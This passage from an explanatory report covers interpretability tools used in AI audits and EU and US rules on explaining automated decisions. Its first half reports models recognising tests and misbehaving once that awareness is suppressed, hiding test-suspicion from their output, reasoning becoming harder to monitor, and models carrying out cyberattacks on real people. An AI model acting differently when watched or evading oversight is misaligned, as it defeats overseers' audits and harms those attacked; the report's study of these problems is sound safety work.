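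Its main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, partly because the model had become good at recognising tests, an ability called evaluation awareness. Anthropic's researchers looked for a direction in activation space that represented this recognition and subtracted it. In simplified form:

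v = h(prompt that looks like a test) − h(prompt that looks real)

h′ = h − c × v

Here h is a list of activations, v is the direction, and c sets the strength of the change. The model misbehaved about 8% of the time when v was subtracted. The best v came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did not beat it.

This is stronger evidence than a reconstruction score, because the tool revealed behaviour that the ordinary tests had missed. The experiment still needs a control, because subtracting any large vector can disturb a model, and some of the 8% might be a side effect. Google DeepMind's team says that distinguishing side effects from the intended effect is a core difficulty of such work.

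The same team still thinks SAEs are good for finding things nobody thought to look for. That would explain why SAEs do worse in most of the comparisons above but still provide clues in audits for hidden habits.

However, usefulness is an incomplete standard for explanations. The researchers who steered Sonnet 4.5 had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside it, so their success is better evidence that the intervention works than that any particular account of the model is right. A useful tool can also fail when the task changes. For example, the team describes a lie detector that catches a model only if it writes "I should lie now". The detector would do well on a benchmark of such cases but miss a model that lies more carefully. The team therefore recommends repeatedly looking for differences between a practice task and the real goal. It does not rule out that complete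 reverse-engineering could succeed with more time.

### How developers use the tools before release

By 2026, Anthropic was regularly using interpretability tools to help assess new models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which put activations into words, contributed to the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions helped to explain the unwanted replies in Russian. They also revealed cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so in its output.

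The NLA's makers caution that its training does not explicitly reward faithfulness, so they used its descriptions as leads and checked them with other methods, such as varying the prompt. The confirmed findings are as reliable as those checks, but nobody can count what the descriptions left out.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published in November 2026, reports statistics based on such readings. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings linked the model's belief that it was being tested to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, against 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

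cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the system card offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is a good one. A link to some choice does not reveal whether the choice would otherwise have been worse, or how much worse. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the audit underestimates the risk in real use. Subtracting the awareness and measuring the change, as with Sonnet 4.5, would address the question, if the side effects are small. The percentages also depend on a chain of tools and judgements like the one behind an SAE label, so an error in reading the activations could affect all four models' scores.

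On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved in the same direction as Google DeepMind's. The team had mainly aimed to explain fully how networks work, building up from their parts. It now gives more weight to research that could affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for misbehaviour that a model does not put into words.

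Lindsey's reasons have more to do with need than with better tools. Developers have relied on reading models' written reasoning, which may be getting less informative. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The team also spends more time investigating incidents, including cyberattacks by models on real people and systems. Investigators want to know what the model believed when it acted, and the written record may not show this.

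None of this shows that reading activations is reliable enough to replace reading text. Lindsey says it has become more urgent to evaluate these monitoring methods, as well as to improve and use them.

Organisations other than AI companies are also interested in explanations. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026) interviewed two quantitative analysts at the bank Barclays about their method for monitoring AI through its internals. Banks have a further reason to be interested, because the law sometimes requires them to give explanations.

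### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018. It restricts decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. Under Article 15, a person can ask the organisation that makes such decisions for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Doshi-Velez and Kim expected the regulation to create a "right to explanation", but lawyers disagreed for years about whether it did. Wording about explaining a particular decision appears only in the introductory recitals, which are not binding by themselves.

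The EU Court of Justice largely settled what explanation people are owed for automated decisions on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. If a company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

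The words "actually applied" matter for explanation methods, because a surrogate model that predicts the same refusals by a different rule would be intelligible but would describe a procedure that nobody applied to this customer.

The court also suggested that a company might meet its duty by explaining the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result. Suppose a lender requires a score of 0.6 and an applicant scores 0.5. The lender could tell her that an extra €5,000 of income would have been enough. An auditor can check this claim by running the model again with the higher income, without inspecting the model's internals. Shapley values cannot reliably show whether such a change would alter the result, as an earlier section explained.

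Even a correct statement of this kind is incomplete. One fewer missed payment might also have raised her score to 0.6, and the lender can choose which change to mention. The ruling does not prescribe a method for choosing.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a separate right covering decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. It applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

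| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | Mainly covers decisions made solely by automated means | A person may have made the final decision |
| Who must explain | The organisation responsible for the data processing | The organisation that used the AI system |
| What they must explain | The logic involved and the expected consequences | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

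The gap between the two is narrower than it looks in the table. In 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the right. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, hiring and education, but its entry on credit excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, so a shopper could not rely on that entry if a fraud model blocked their payment.

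Under the original Act, Article 86 and the main rules for listed high-risk systems were both due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027. The delay covers the chapter that classifies high-risk systems and sets their requirements. Article 86 is in a different chapter but refers to high-risk systems, so it is debatable how much people can use it before the classification rules apply.

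### Does anyone have to test the explanation method?

Neither European law expressly requires anyone to validate an explanation method. The AI Act comes closest in its rules for high-risk systems. The instructions for these systems must describe, where applicable, any features that help to explain the output. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the available interpretation tools. The Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, but only for the system's own output. A developer could therefore report that a credit model is right 90% of the time without measuring whether its explanations match what the model does.

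American guidance has been more direct. Lenders there must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for a decision, and those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. A 2022 circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, noted that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model. It said that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of these approximations, and warned that this may not be possible for less interpretable models. The circular interpreted existing law and did not specify a test, an acceptable error or what a lender should do when two methods give different principal reasons.

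In Europe, the check is more likely to come after a complaint. Under the 2025 ruling, an authority or court can obtain details that the company withheld from the customer. The authority or court could then compare the explanation with the model, if the company has kept the version used for the decision and someone has the expertise to run it.
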